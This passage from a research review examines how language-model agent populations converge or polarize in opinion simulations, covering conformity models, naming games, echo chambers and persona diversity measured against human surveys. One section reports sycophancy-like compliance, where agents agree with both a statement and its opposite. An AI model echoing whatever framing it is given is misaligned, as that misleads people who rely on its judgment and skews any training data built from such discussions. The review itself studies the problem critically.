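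A, B and C started at 0, 0.2 and 1 and agreed on 0.35 under DeGroot's rule. If the backbone also pulls them weakly towards 0.8, with $\delta = 0.05$, their disagreement halves every 0.93 rounds instead of every round, a difference that noisy data would hide. Their weighted average, however, covers half the distance from 0.35 to 0.8 in 14 rounds and reaches 0.79 after 80. From the network alone, we could still predict when the three will agree, but we would be wrong about the value they agree on. This is consistent with Dhayalkar's simulations, in which connectivity explained none of the variation in the final mean.

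The argument requires every agent to have the same $b$. Agents running on models with different biases would keep some of their differences.

### Conformity against bias

Agents may agree because they share a bias or because they conform, adopting whatever position most others hold. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured bias and conformity separately for nine models and 100 pairs of opposed opinions, from "pizza" and "pasta" to "right to die (euthanasia)" and "preserve life at all costs".

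In the main experiments 50 agents each support opinion A or B. The program picks one agent at random, shows it a shuffled list of the others' opinions and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no persona, hears no reasons and doesn't remember its own last answer. The state of the group is

$$m = \frac{N_A - N_B}{N},$$

which is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if they are evenly split. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that the agent chooses A followed one formula:

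$$P(m) = \tfrac12\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}.$$

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, $\beta$ measures conformity, and $h$ measures the model's bias towards A. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, for example, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 60% of the time. It chooses A 88% of the time if 70% of the group supports A, and 23% of the time if only 30% does.

The same formula appears in the Curie–Weiss model of magnetism, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others while an outside field pulls them in one direction. Just as a magnet can stay magnetised against a weak field, a group of agents can keep an opinion that its backbone model disfavours. We can use the formula to predict when this will happen.

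Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1. The average choice of the next agent is then $2P(m) - 1$, or $\tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. If this is higher than $m$, the group drifts towards A, and if it is lower, towards B. The group comes to rest where

$$m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)].$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$ there are three solutions, at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The middle one corresponds to 40% support for A and separates the two outcomes. A group that starts above 40% moves to near-unanimous support for A, while one that starts below it moves until about 48 of the 50 agents support B, even though the model is biased toward A.

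As the bias towards A grows, the watershed and the lower resting point move towards each other, meet and disappear. Where they meet, the tanh curve only just touches the straight line $m$, so both have a slope of 1:

$$\beta\,\bigl(1 - \tanh^2[\beta(m+h)]\bigr) = 1.$$

At a resting point the tanh equals $m$, so this becomes $\beta(1-m^2) = 1$, and $m = -\sqrt{1-1/\beta}$. Putting this value back into the resting condition and solving for $h$ gives the boundary:

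$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 2$ the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A model with that bias picks its favoured opinion 74% of the time when the group is evenly split, so an early majority can override even a strong preference. For $\beta = 4$ the boundary doubles to 0.54. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the group can't lock at all. With no bias, it stays roughly evenly split because the agents' choices are too random to sustain a majority.

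More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 pairs per model by starting groups at 95% support for the opinion their model disfavoured. The boundary separated the pairs on which groups stayed with that opinion from the pairs on which they returned to the model's preference. Gemma groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification, but when 90% of agents started with biological sex classification, almost every group kept it. Gemma groups chose renewable energy over fossil fuels whatever the starting split.

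De Marzo and colleagues call the locked state "collective misalignment", but the group is misaligned only with the model's own bias. On a contested question, there is no reason to think that bias is the right answer, and a locked group at least reflects its starting majority. Someone generating training data has reason to worry whether or not the group locks. The backbone model decides the result unless the group is locked, when the starting majority does. If conformity is strong, the minority nearly disappears in both cases.

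A starting majority is also easy to create. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn supporters of biological sex classification to a group of 50 Gemma agents. The group switched to that position and kept it after the supporters were removed. For some pairs, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough.

The set-up probably exaggerates conformity, since an agent with no memory, persona or arguments has little to base its choice on except a list of other agents' choices. The S-shaped curve appeared under all five prompt wordings tested, but $\beta$ and $h$ changed enough with the wording to move some pairs across the boundary. Scale seems unlikely to solve the problem. Larger models in the same family tended to conform more, and in larger groups the bias weakened while conformity held steady or grew. Mixing backbone models might not help much either, because most pairs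 of models leaned the same way across topics.

### Small biases in large groups

Agents can also develop a shared preference that none of them had at the start. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents play a naming game. Two random agents each pick one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a memory of its last five turns, and its prompt doesn't mention a wider group. Populations running on Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on a single letter by about round 15, while those running on Llama 2 70B took longer.

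Agents earn points for matching, so they are expected to reach consensus, but each model's populations chose some letters more often than others even though any letter would have worked equally well. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a version with two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first turn and 48.7% in their second. Neither figure differs significantly from half, so a developer who tested single agents before the game would have found no bias. In the third turn, the share choosing M rose to 56.3% because the model reacts unevenly to failed matches. An agent that played M against Q, switched to Q and then met M went back to M 85% of the time, whereas an agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45% of the time. From then on, agents met M more often, which made M a safer choice.

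Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, examined how the number of agents affects which word they agree on. They recorded how four models respond to every possible memory in a game with two words that carried social meaning, then simulated large groups from the recorded probabilities. Given "White" and "African", a single GPT-4o agent had no clear preference, but groups of three agreed on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. Interaction could also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", while groups of six or more favoured "gay".

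Luck in the first few turns decides the outcome in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, where a slight but consistent advantage wins every time. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time gives a majority of heads in 51.5% of sets of three tosses but in about 98% of sets of 10,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. There were exceptions. For example, large Llama groups often failed to agree on either "old" or "young".

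Choosing a word for points is very different from discussing euthanasia, although Flint and colleagues found the same effect of group size when agents also gave short reasons for their choices. The result undermines repetition as a check on simulated consensus. A developer who gets the same answer from a hundred runs of a large simulation may think it is robust, but a tiny bias in a large group would produce the same outcome.

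### Compromise, answer format and framing

On questions with a middle option, agents often agree on the middle. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025), 18 agents without personas decided whether an item should receive full, partial or no funding. The agents ran on either Llama 3 70B or Mistral 7B and exchanged opinions in random pairs for 90 rounds. In one version, agents picked their new opinion from the three options. Cisneros-Velarde tried 63 combinations of topic and starting opinions in which the agents didn't all agree at first. In 83% of these combinations for Llama and 97% for Mistral, all 20 runs ended with every agent choosing partial funding.

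One of the items was "destructive bombs", which moved the agents towards refusing the money when they could answer freely, but not when the answers were multiple-choice. Llama agents raised moral objections, and in groups where 16 of the 18 agents initially favoured full funding, 83% gave none by the end. Mistral agents objected less. When all agents started in favour of fully funding the bombs, 77% of Mistral agents still favoured it at the end, compared with 6% of Llama agents. Cisneros-Velarde found that agents tended to keep a position if the agent they met already shared it, sometimes giving the agreement as their reason.

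Letting agents answer freely instead of choosing from a list also preserved slightly more variety on neutral topics. When half of the Llama agents wanted full funding for an unnamed "Thing A" and half wanted none, 82% ended up wanting partial funding, 16% none and 3% full. Letting agents see their two previous opinions reduced consensus as well. In the multiple-choice version, the share of combinations that always ended in partial funding fell to 67% for Llama and 73% for Mistral.

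The wording of the statement under debate can determine which opinion agents converge on. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. The researchers chose it because it has no scientific answer. In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion, and the other accepted the argument, rejected it or ignored it, moving at most one step on a seven-point scale. When the statement was that the ship is the same, populations running on Mistral 7B came to agree with it. They also came to agree with the opposite statement, that the ship is different, when they debated that instead.

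Cau and colleagues first attributed the agents' agreement to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell others what they want to hear, but dropped this explanation after testing it. A sycophantic agent should accept whatever its partner argues, but in the revised version of their paper, Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of opinions that were more favourable to the statement than their own and as few as 20% of those that were less favourable. Llama 3 8B agents showed the same preference less strongly and were less ready to reject an argument. With the "different" wording, Llama populations ended in mild disagreement. The new conclusion is in the title of the published paper, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025).

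The acceptance rates are good evidence, but a second argument, based on a toy simulation, is less convincing. In the simulation, agents always moved towards their partner's opinion, and most ended at "strongly disagree", unlike the real agents. But this rule has no built-in direction and should lead evenly spread opinions to the middle, so the result may reflect some detail of the simulation.

The evidence also covers only sycophancy towards the other agent. Agents that endorse both a statement and its opposite still seem too compliant, but with the question rather than with each other. A developer can easily check for this by running the discussion twice, once on "euthanasia is acceptable" and once on "euthanasia is unacceptable".

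The agents' agreement doesn't show that their arguments were good. Cau and colleagues' classifier detected a logical fallacy in roughly a fifth of the arguments, and listeners changed their opinion after 54% to 79% of these fallacious arguments, depending on the model and set-up.

### Telling the explanations apart

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that the backbone model itself steers the outcome. Republican and Democratic agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration with a third agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American". With GPT-3.5, the third agent hardly moved and the partisans drifted towards its position. They drifted towards the same position when it was absent, and Republicans did so even when they talked only to other Republicans. Chuang and colleagues had already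 seen agents converge on scientific facts, but these agents also converged on subjective questions.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then changed the model's bias and kept the personas the same. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. In new debates using the fine-tuned model, all the agents, including the Democrats, shifted towards Republican positions. This is stronger evidence of the bias's effect than a correlation would be. Conformity and sycophancy can only spread opinions that someone in the group already expresses, so neither explains why the same personas would end up with different positions when the model changes.

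Bias can't be the whole explanation, though, since De Marzo and colleagues' locked groups agreed on the opposite of what their model preferred. The balance between the two forces varies between models, and measuring it requires a control group that doesn't talk. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) included one. Ten agents with one-sentence personas discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds, answering the same six survey questions after each round. Opinions ran from −1 to 1, and their standard deviation fell from 0.47 in all six models tested, to between 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5. In the control, the agents answered the survey just as often but neither wrote nor read statements.

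| Backbone model | Final spread with discussion | Final spread without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much without discussion, so discussion explains none of their agreement. It explains nearly half of the fall in diversity among GPT-5.6 Sol agents. GPT-4.1 agents grew further apart without discussion, and discussion prevented this. Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended further apart with discussion than without it.

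The result changed when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used personas firmly committed to one side. Without discussion, every agent in the five models tested kept to its side for all 20 rounds. With discussion, 40% of the Claude Opus 5 agents had left their assigned side by the end, and the spread was 0.18 instead of 0.41. Agents running on the same model therefore drifted into agreement on their own when their personas were weak, but agreed through one another's influence when their personas were strong. These figures come from a few runs per condition on one economic issue, and the control removed writing statements as well as reading them. Still, repeating a survey without discussion takes little effort, and a developer who skips it can't tell whether the agents persuaded one another or would have given the same answers anyway.

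## When simulated populations polarize or stay divided

Some simulated populations keep the differences they started with, and a few split into two camps even though many of their members began in the middle. For a developer who wants to copy these set-ups to avoid consensus collapse, it matters whether the division developed among the agents or the researchers supplied it through the instructions, the starting opinions or the rule that decides who talks to whom.

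### Instructions to resist persuasion

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed 15 topics with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Each agent had a persona and a starting belief, with two agents at each point on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In each of 100 steps, one random agent wrote a tweet, another reacted to it, and a separate language model scored the reaction.

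The standard deviation of the agents' opinions started at 1.49 and fell to an average of 0.60 when the claim was false and 0.66 when it was true. The agents mostly drifted towards the scientific consensus, and they did the same when they answered repeatedly without talking to anyone. Even when all ten began by strongly agreeing that global warming is a hoax, they ended up disagreeing, with an average opinion of −1.3.

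Chuang and colleagues then told the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe information that supports one's existing views. A mild instruction raised the final standard deviation to 0.87 for false claims and 0.95 for true ones. A strong instruction, which told agents to "completely dismiss" contradicting information, raised it to 1.24 and 1.52.

Chuang and colleagues accurately describe this as fragmentation, but the discussion didn't create it. The strong instruction all but forbids agents to change their minds, and they ended about as far apart as the researchers had placed them. Every topic also had a correct answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about contested questions.

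Instructions like this are common. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations with language-model agents, using six recent models to judge whether the prompts steered the outcome. These models flagged 50.6% of the simulations, and the figure was similar for studies of polarization and echo chambers. The models agreed only moderately with human judges and were too quick to flag personality descriptions, so the true share may be lower. The audit also reran five experiments. In one, a line in the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias when they heard a false news story. Without that line, the share who believed the story fell from 56% to 33%.

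### Echo chambers

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly hear opinions that reinforce their own. Ohagi (2024), in *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, built one for 100 agents running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They discussed whether AI should have human rights and whether students with a master's degree should take a job or start a doctorate. The agents began evenly spread over five stances from −2 to 2, and in each of ten turns every agent heard five others. An agent with a positive stance $s_i$ chose an agent with stance $s_j$ with a relative weight of

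$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(s_j-s_i)}},$$

and the rule for negative stances is the mirror image. With $\alpha = 1$, an agent at 1 gives a weight of 0.73 to an agent at 2 and 0.12 to one at −1, so it is about six times as likely to pick a given extreme ally as a given mild opponent. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it is a little over twice as likely. The rule therefore does more than group similar agents together, because it makes them listen to allies more extreme than themselves.

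The table shows how many of the 100 GPT-4 agents ended at each extreme, averaged over three runs.

| Question | Language | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights for AI | English | 99 must not, 0 must | 55 must not, 45 must |
| Rights for AI | Japanese | 77 must not, 19 must | 57 must not, 43 must |
| Job or doctorate | English | 50 job, 40 doctorate | 43 job, 43 doctorate |
| Job or doctorate | Japanese | All neutral | All neutral |

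An echo chamber is not enough to divide a population. When the contact rule changed, agents discussing AI rights in English went from nearly unanimous to almost evenly split. The same change had no effect on the career question in Japanese, and every agent became neutral. GPT-3.5 agents speaking Japanese also agreed in every setting.

Polarization may not require agents to meet like-minded partners more often, either. GPT-4 agents speaking English split over the career question even with the weaker setting, and Ohagi reports that results did not differ significantly at lower values of $\alpha$, including zero, where stance has no effect on who meets whom. Nobody told these agents to resist persuasion, and 90 of them ended at an extreme, although only 40 had started there. This is some of the better evidence that language-model agents can polarize on their own, though it covers only one question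 in one language.

Ohagi's measurements also suggest why echo chambers can push opinions outwards. A regression predicted each agent's next stance from its previous stance and the average stance it heard. For GPT-4 discussing AI rights in English, the weights were 0.72 and 0.53, respectively. They add up to 1.25, whereas they would add up to 1 if agents were averaging. If two opposing camps each heard only their own opinion, the gap between them would grow by a quarter every turn until they reached the ends of the scale.

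### Agents that choose their own contacts

In Ohagi's simulation, a formula chose the agents' contacts. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents decided whether to talk to an existing contact or a stranger, and whether to keep the contact afterwards. The agents had no personas and began with opinions on one American political issue. At the start, 40% of them were neutral and the rest were spread over both sides.

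The share of neutral agents fell to 22.5% on which party to support, 5.1% on banning abortion and 0.4% on gun control, while the others split into a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. By the end, between 48.5% and 88.3% of interactions took place within a camp, depending on the issue, although the agents had no instruction to prefer their own side.

The researchers measured polarization as the average distance from neutral,

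$$s_{\text{pol}} = \sum_{k=-2}^{2} |k|\,f_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the share of agents with opinion $k$. This is really a measure of extremity. A population split evenly between −2 and 2 scores the maximum of 2, and so does one in which everybody is at 2. The shares of agents in each camp are better evidence of a division than this score.

In a further experiment, Piao and colleagues replaced the agents' own choice of contacts with random meetings or a fixed network, and one camp came to dominate. The division therefore depended on agents being able to choose their contacts. Random meetings introduced after the camps had formed, however, reduced polarization only slightly. Telling agents to be open-minded worked better, but still lowered the polarization score by only 11.8%.

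The left-leaning camp was larger at first. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched sides after talking to an agent who agreed with them, which suggests model bias. Piao and colleagues then had agents check their messages and new opinions, and rewrite any that were inconsistent with their current position. After this change, the camps were balanced. They conclude that the polarization comes from interaction and not from the model's bias. This is a reasonable explanation for the existence of two camps, which formed before they added the check, but a less convincing one for the camps' equal size, because the check works as an instruction not to drift.

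Fixed networks don't always produce one dominant camp. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a recommendation algorithm determined whom each agent heard. The agents matched observed polarization more closely than the Friedkin–Johnsen and bounded-confidence models did. This counts in favour of such simulations, but the researchers again chose the algorithm.

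### Homophily, group size and hostile neighbours

Homophily is the tendency to form ties with people like oneself. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau and colleagues varied it, again with the Ship of Theseus as the topic. They placed 100 agents on five networks, ranging from one with ties mainly between opposing groups to one with ties mainly within groups. Each agent began at one end of a seven-point scale. An agent that rejected its partner's argument moved one step away, so the researchers had built repulsion into the rules.

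In simulations with two groups of 50, agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved quickly towards agreeing with the statement when most ties crossed between groups. More homophily slowed the shift, and at the highest level the population ended up scattered over several opinions. Homophily made no difference to agents running on Gemma 3 4B. About half of them stayed at each extreme for all 100 rounds, even on the network where agents talked mainly to opponents.

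Gemma's apparent polarization can persist without any agent changing its opinion. An agent at the end of the scale can't move further out, so one that rejects or ignores every argument stays where the researchers put it. The division was also fragile. When Cau and colleagues told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, Gemma agents with many ties to the other group moved towards agreement with the statement.

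A minority opinion can sometimes win over most of the population. When ten agents supported the statement and the other 90 strongly opposed it, most Llama agents that had access to their neighbours' opinions came to support it, except at the highest level of homophily. Gemma's minority grew only on the network with the least homophily, and elsewhere the majority stayed near 90%. The Llama minority probably won because it held the favourable opinion, which Llama agents readily accept. A minority opposing the statement might have vanished, but Cau and colleagues did not test this.

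Ties can be hostile as well as absent. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated 9,600 communities of 32 agents, using GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent received its messages in two lists, one from friendly contacts and one from unfriendly ones. To measure an opinion $o_i$, the researchers asked for a yes-or-no vote five times and averaged the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. They then computed the net opinion $n$ and the conviction $c$ of the group:

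$$n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i o_i, \qquad c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i o_i^2.$$

A net opinion of $n = 0$ can mean that half the agents are firmly for and half firmly against ($c = 1$), or that everyone is nearly indifferent ($c$ close to zero). The variance of the opinions is $c - n^2$, so $n$ and $c$ together distinguish consensus, polarization and indifference.

Conviction rose over the eight rounds in every setting, and communities moved out of indifference. El and colleagues fitted a model similar to De Marzo's to the votes. They found that agents, who knew which contacts were unfriendly, were pulled toward friendly contacts more strongly than they were pushed away from unfriendly ones, which favours consensus over polarization. The paper also reports the share of communities in each state, but the researchers set the cut-offs to make the three groups equal in size, so those shares don't show how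 often communities polarize.

### Personality

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, varied the agents' personalities. Each society had 100 agents with levels of the "Big Five" traits, and most ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The agents read a feed that favoured popular posts and posts close to their own opinion, and they could follow or unfollow one another. Private surveys recorded their opinions on a scale from −3 to 3.

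After 30 rounds, the average variance of opinions was 2.71 in societies of highly neurotic agents, 1.34 in societies with medium levels of every trait, and 0.30 in societies of highly agreeable agents. In typical runs on gun control, the neurotic society split 51 to 49 and the agreeable one 98 to 2. Making agents more open to new experience increased polarization in disagreeable societies but reduced it in agreeable ones.

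Bin Tareaf also distinguishes how far apart opinions are from how separated the people who hold them are. Societies with more varied personalities had more widely spread opinions but mixed more between camps. One measure of separation subtracts the share of ties between camps from the share within them. If ties form at random, a society split 98 to 2 scores about 0.92, because nearly everyone shares the majority view, while one split 50 to 50 scores about zero. Near-unanimity can therefore look like a severe echo chamber, so Bin Tareaf warns against reading this score without the variance in opinions.

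These differences start with the prompt, which describes the level of each trait in words, up to "extremely high". An agent described as highly neurotic might give more extreme answers to any survey, even if no other agent had influenced it. Bin Tareaf added a neutral, non-political question to detect this, and the answers showed that one measure failed to replicate in another model family because of a difference in response style. The personality results show that a developer can change how much agents disagree by rewriting their personas, but they give no reason to prefer one level of disagreement over another.

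### Whether interaction alone can divide a population

There is a plausible way for two camps to develop without any instruction to disagree. Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents that learn both what to believe and whom to trust. Suppose an agent thinks a statement is true with probability $a$, and that the speaker reports the opposite of the truth with probability $d$. The probability of hearing the statement is

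$$Z = a(1-d) + (1-a)d.$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $d = 0.7$, $Z$ is 0.46. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief in the statement falls to 0.18/0.46, or 0.39, because a speaker it distrusts endorsed the statement. The probability it assigns to the speaker being unreliable also falls, to 0.61, because the two agreed.

Repeated over many issues, this creates a feedback loop. Agents that agree by chance come to trust and learn from each other, while agents that disagree come to distrust each other and adopt the opposite of what they hear. In simulations of 100 agents with random starting opinions, the population split into two camps without any bias between groups.

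But these agents were simple mathematical learners. Caticha and colleagues tested only the update rule on a language model. The model's opinion changed in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86.0% of 712. The opinion test told the model how accurate an analyst had been on twenty earlier questions. Believing the opposite is sensible if the analyst is usually wrong, but a political opponent isn't usually wrong in this way. The language models that Yang tested did not move away from hostile neighbours.

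Models may also produce camps because they recognise the experiment. According to a well-known theory in social psychology, a group of three is stable, or "balanced", when all three are friends or when two friends share an enemy. This pattern can divide a larger population into two hostile blocs. In an earlier simulation, agents followed the theory. In the audit's rerun, 60.7% of triads were balanced when the prompt listed everyone's relationships, and some agents cited the theory. When agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4%. An agent with two friends who were enemies usually remarked on the tension and kept both friendships.

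Language-model agents can therefore divide through interaction, as they did in Piao's freely formed networks and on Ohagi's career question. More often, the apparently emergent division is a difference that researchers assigned and the set-up prevents agents from losing. To tell the two apart, researchers can start the agents with moderate views, remove any instruction about how to treat opponents and see whether camps still form. Nobody has shown that the result of this test would hold across models, languages and questions.

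### Platforms for agents

Social networks populated by agents might offer a natural version of this test. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy analysed seven million posts and interactions by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai over a year and found both homophily and social influence. *GraphWake* (2026) lists competing positions in threads from "submolts", the forums of the agent network Moltbook. In one thread with 52 agents, some argued that structured self-tests are an honest way to study whether an agent has a self, others argued that such tests mainly reveal beliefs absorbed from training, and others argued that there is only pattern-matching to find.

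A list of positions doesn't measure diversity, because it doesn't show how many agents hold each one. It is even harder to tell where the differences come from. People set up the agents on these platforms and can write their characters and instructions, so two agents may disagree because their owners do. Homophily doesn't show that interaction caused the differences either, since agents that users gave similar interests would find one another without changing any opinion. To separate the effects of setup and interaction, researchers would need each agent's original instructions, its answers to the same questions before and after it joined, and a copy of the agent that never joined.

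### Imposed polarization as alignment data

If a developer told the five agents discussing euthanasia to dismiss every opposing argument, the farmer would still be at 1 and the widower at 9 after the last round, and the standard deviation would still be 2.83. The discussion would add no information about what people think, because the developer chose those ratings. It would also produce bad examples of reasoning, since the agents would dismiss even sound evidence about, for example, whether legal euthanasia puts pressure on disabled people.

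The size of each camp is no more informative. Ohagi's 55 to 45 split on AI rights depended on $\alpha$, and Bin Tareaf's 51 to 49 split depended on a personality setting. Neither split is an estimate of public opinion. On euthanasia, an even split would be as wrong for Kosovo as unanimity would be for Denmark. Polarization can also remove opinions. A population with only two extremes no longer includes the nurse's conditional support, just as the consensus left out the farmer's objection.

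A divided population may still give the trained model only one view. The majority-vote method of Samanta and colleagues pairs every majority answer with every minority answer and marks the majority answer as preferred. A group split 99 to 1 produces 99 preference pairs, while one split 55 to 45 produces 2,475, all of which teach the model to reject the minority's reasoning.

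## How much diversity personas provide and how interaction reduces it

A simulated group can end with too little disagreement even if its discussion removes none, because the personas may give similar answers before anyone speaks. Let $D_H$ be the diversity of the people the agents represent, $D_0$ the diversity of the agents' first answers, and $D_T$ their diversity after $T$ rounds. The total shortfall is then

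$$D_H - D_T = (D_H - D_0) + (D_0 - D_T),$$

where $D_H - D_0$ is what the personas fail to supply and $D_0 - D_T$ is what interaction removes. Better discussion rules can protect existing disagreement, but they can't supply views that the personas never expressed.

### Five cultures answer one survey

In June 2026 Xu and colleagues published measurements of both quantities. They used 223 questions about values from the 2017–2020 wave of the World Values Survey. In the main experiments, five agents represented Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, and each persona was a single instruction to answer as a respondent from that country, following its typical values. If two agents give the answers $x_k$ and $y_k$ to question $k$, the distance between them is

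$$\text{Div}(x,y) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k-y_k)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \Delta_k^2}},$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the largest possible gap on the question (3 if it has four options). The diversity of the group is the average distance over all pairs, multiplied by 100.

Squaring the differences gives questions with long answer scales a lot of weight. Suppose a survey has one question with four options and one with ten. Two agents who choose opposite ends of the four-option scale and agree on the other question are 32 points apart. If they instead agree on the four-option question and choose opposite ends of the ten-option scale, they are 95 points apart.

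For the human benchmark, Xu and colleagues took each country's most common answer to every question. The resulting five answer sheets score 44.07. None of the 18 backbone models scored that high when running all five agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.12, Qwen2.5 32B was lowest with 20.44, and the average was 28.8. The table compares the oldest and newest model tested from each developer.

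| Developer | Oldest model tested | Diversity | Newest model tested | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 25.46 | GPT-5.4 | 25.06 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28.85 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.44 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.12 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.55 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 25.18 | Grok 4.3 | 27.42 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 32B | 20.44 | Qwen3.5 27B | 29.82 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B | 34.98 | Llama 4 Scout | 23.60 |

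The models differ in size and type, so these aren't clean comparisons, but they give little reason to expect newer models to close the gap.

Some of the agents' diversity is random noise. When Xu and colleagues told all five agents to be Chinese, the groups still scored between 4.57 and 15.21, depending on the model. If this noise is independent of the cultural differences, their squares add, so a score of 30 with a noise level of 12 would reflect a cultural difference of about $\sqrt{30^2-12^2} = 27.5$. The correction is modest, but it widens the gap between agents and humans, because each human answer sheet is based on a large sample of respondents and so contains little noise to remove.

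The benchmark is also easy to meet because it leaves out all disagreement within a country. An agent could give Denmark's most common answer on euthanasia without representing any of the Danes who disagree with that answer.

Choosing other countries did little to increase diversity. Xu and colleagues tried all 11,628 sets of five from 19 countries on three recent models, and the most diverse sets scored only 29.2 to 35.5. As the group grew from 2 to 19 agents, it fell further behind a human group of the same size. The researchers also checked all 1.89 million ways of assigning 18 backbone models to five agents, but mixing models raised the highest diversity score by only 1.65 points.

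### Accurate agents that are too alike

Developers usually test a persona by comparing it with the people it represents. Xu and colleagues did this by scoring each agent's alignment as 1 minus its distance from its own country's answer sheet. Across the 18 models, alignment and diversity had a correlation of −0.12. With so few models, the true correlation could lie between −0.56 and 0.37, so a moderate relationship remains possible. But Grok 3 agents were close to their countries' answers and too similar to one another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro agents were more diverse but less aligned.

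Simple geometry explains how accurate agents can be too alike. If agents are on average a distance $e$ from their own countries' answers, the triangle inequality gives

$$D_0 \ge D_H - 2e.$$

Grok 3's score of 25.18 is 18.9 points below the human figure. An average error of 9.4 points would be enough to produce this gap if every agent erred towards the others. A test that scores agents one at a time measures only the 9.4-point error and doesn't distinguish errors towards the group's middle from errors in other directions. The inequality guarantees human-level diversity when alignment is perfect, but alignment has to be very high before we can infer much about the group from it.

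### Missing differences within a group

Professional philosophers are a good test of disagreement among informed people. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, built agents from the public profiles of 277 philosophers, including their specialisms and where and when they took their doctorates. The agents answered 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey, on subjects from arguments for God's existence to capital punishment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance in the real philosophers' answers averaged 0.062 per question. Across the seven models tested, including a Llama model that Shi and Haupt had fine-tuned, the average ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high, and the human standard deviation 1.2 to 1.5 times as high. On ten questions, every philosopher that Claude simulated gave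 the same answer.

The models also exaggerated how strongly a philosopher's background predicts their views. Among the 1,785 philosophers in the full survey, the strongest correlation between a background feature and a view was 0.29, whereas GPT-5.1 produced one of 0.93. Specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but the models made the gap 69 points. The models may have invented some links. Four had philosophers of biology strongly favouring a biological account of personal identity, an association that the full survey doesn't support.

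Shi and Haupt interpret this as stereotyping, but part of it may come from how they ran the models. Human variance has two parts,

$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{E}[\text{Var}(y \mid p)] + \text{Var}(\text{E}[y \mid p]),$$

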